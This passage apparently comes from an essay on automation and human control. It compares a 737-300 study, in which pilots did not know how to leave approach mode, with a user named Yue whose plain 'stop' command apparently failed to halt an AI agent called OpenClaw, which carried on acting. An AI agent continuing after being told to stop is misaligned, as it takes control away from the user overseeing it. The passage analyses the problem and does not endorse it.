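The taxonomy also draws attention to the problem of getting a machine to stop, which the six predictions leave out. In the 737-300 study, researchers asked 20 pilots how they would leave approach mode if a controller told them to change course and altitude because of other traffic when the aircraft was already following the radio beams to the runway. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, but it would have had no effect. If a plain "stop" really was the command that OpenClaw recognised, Yue was in much the same position as those six, using what looked like the right control while the agent carried on.
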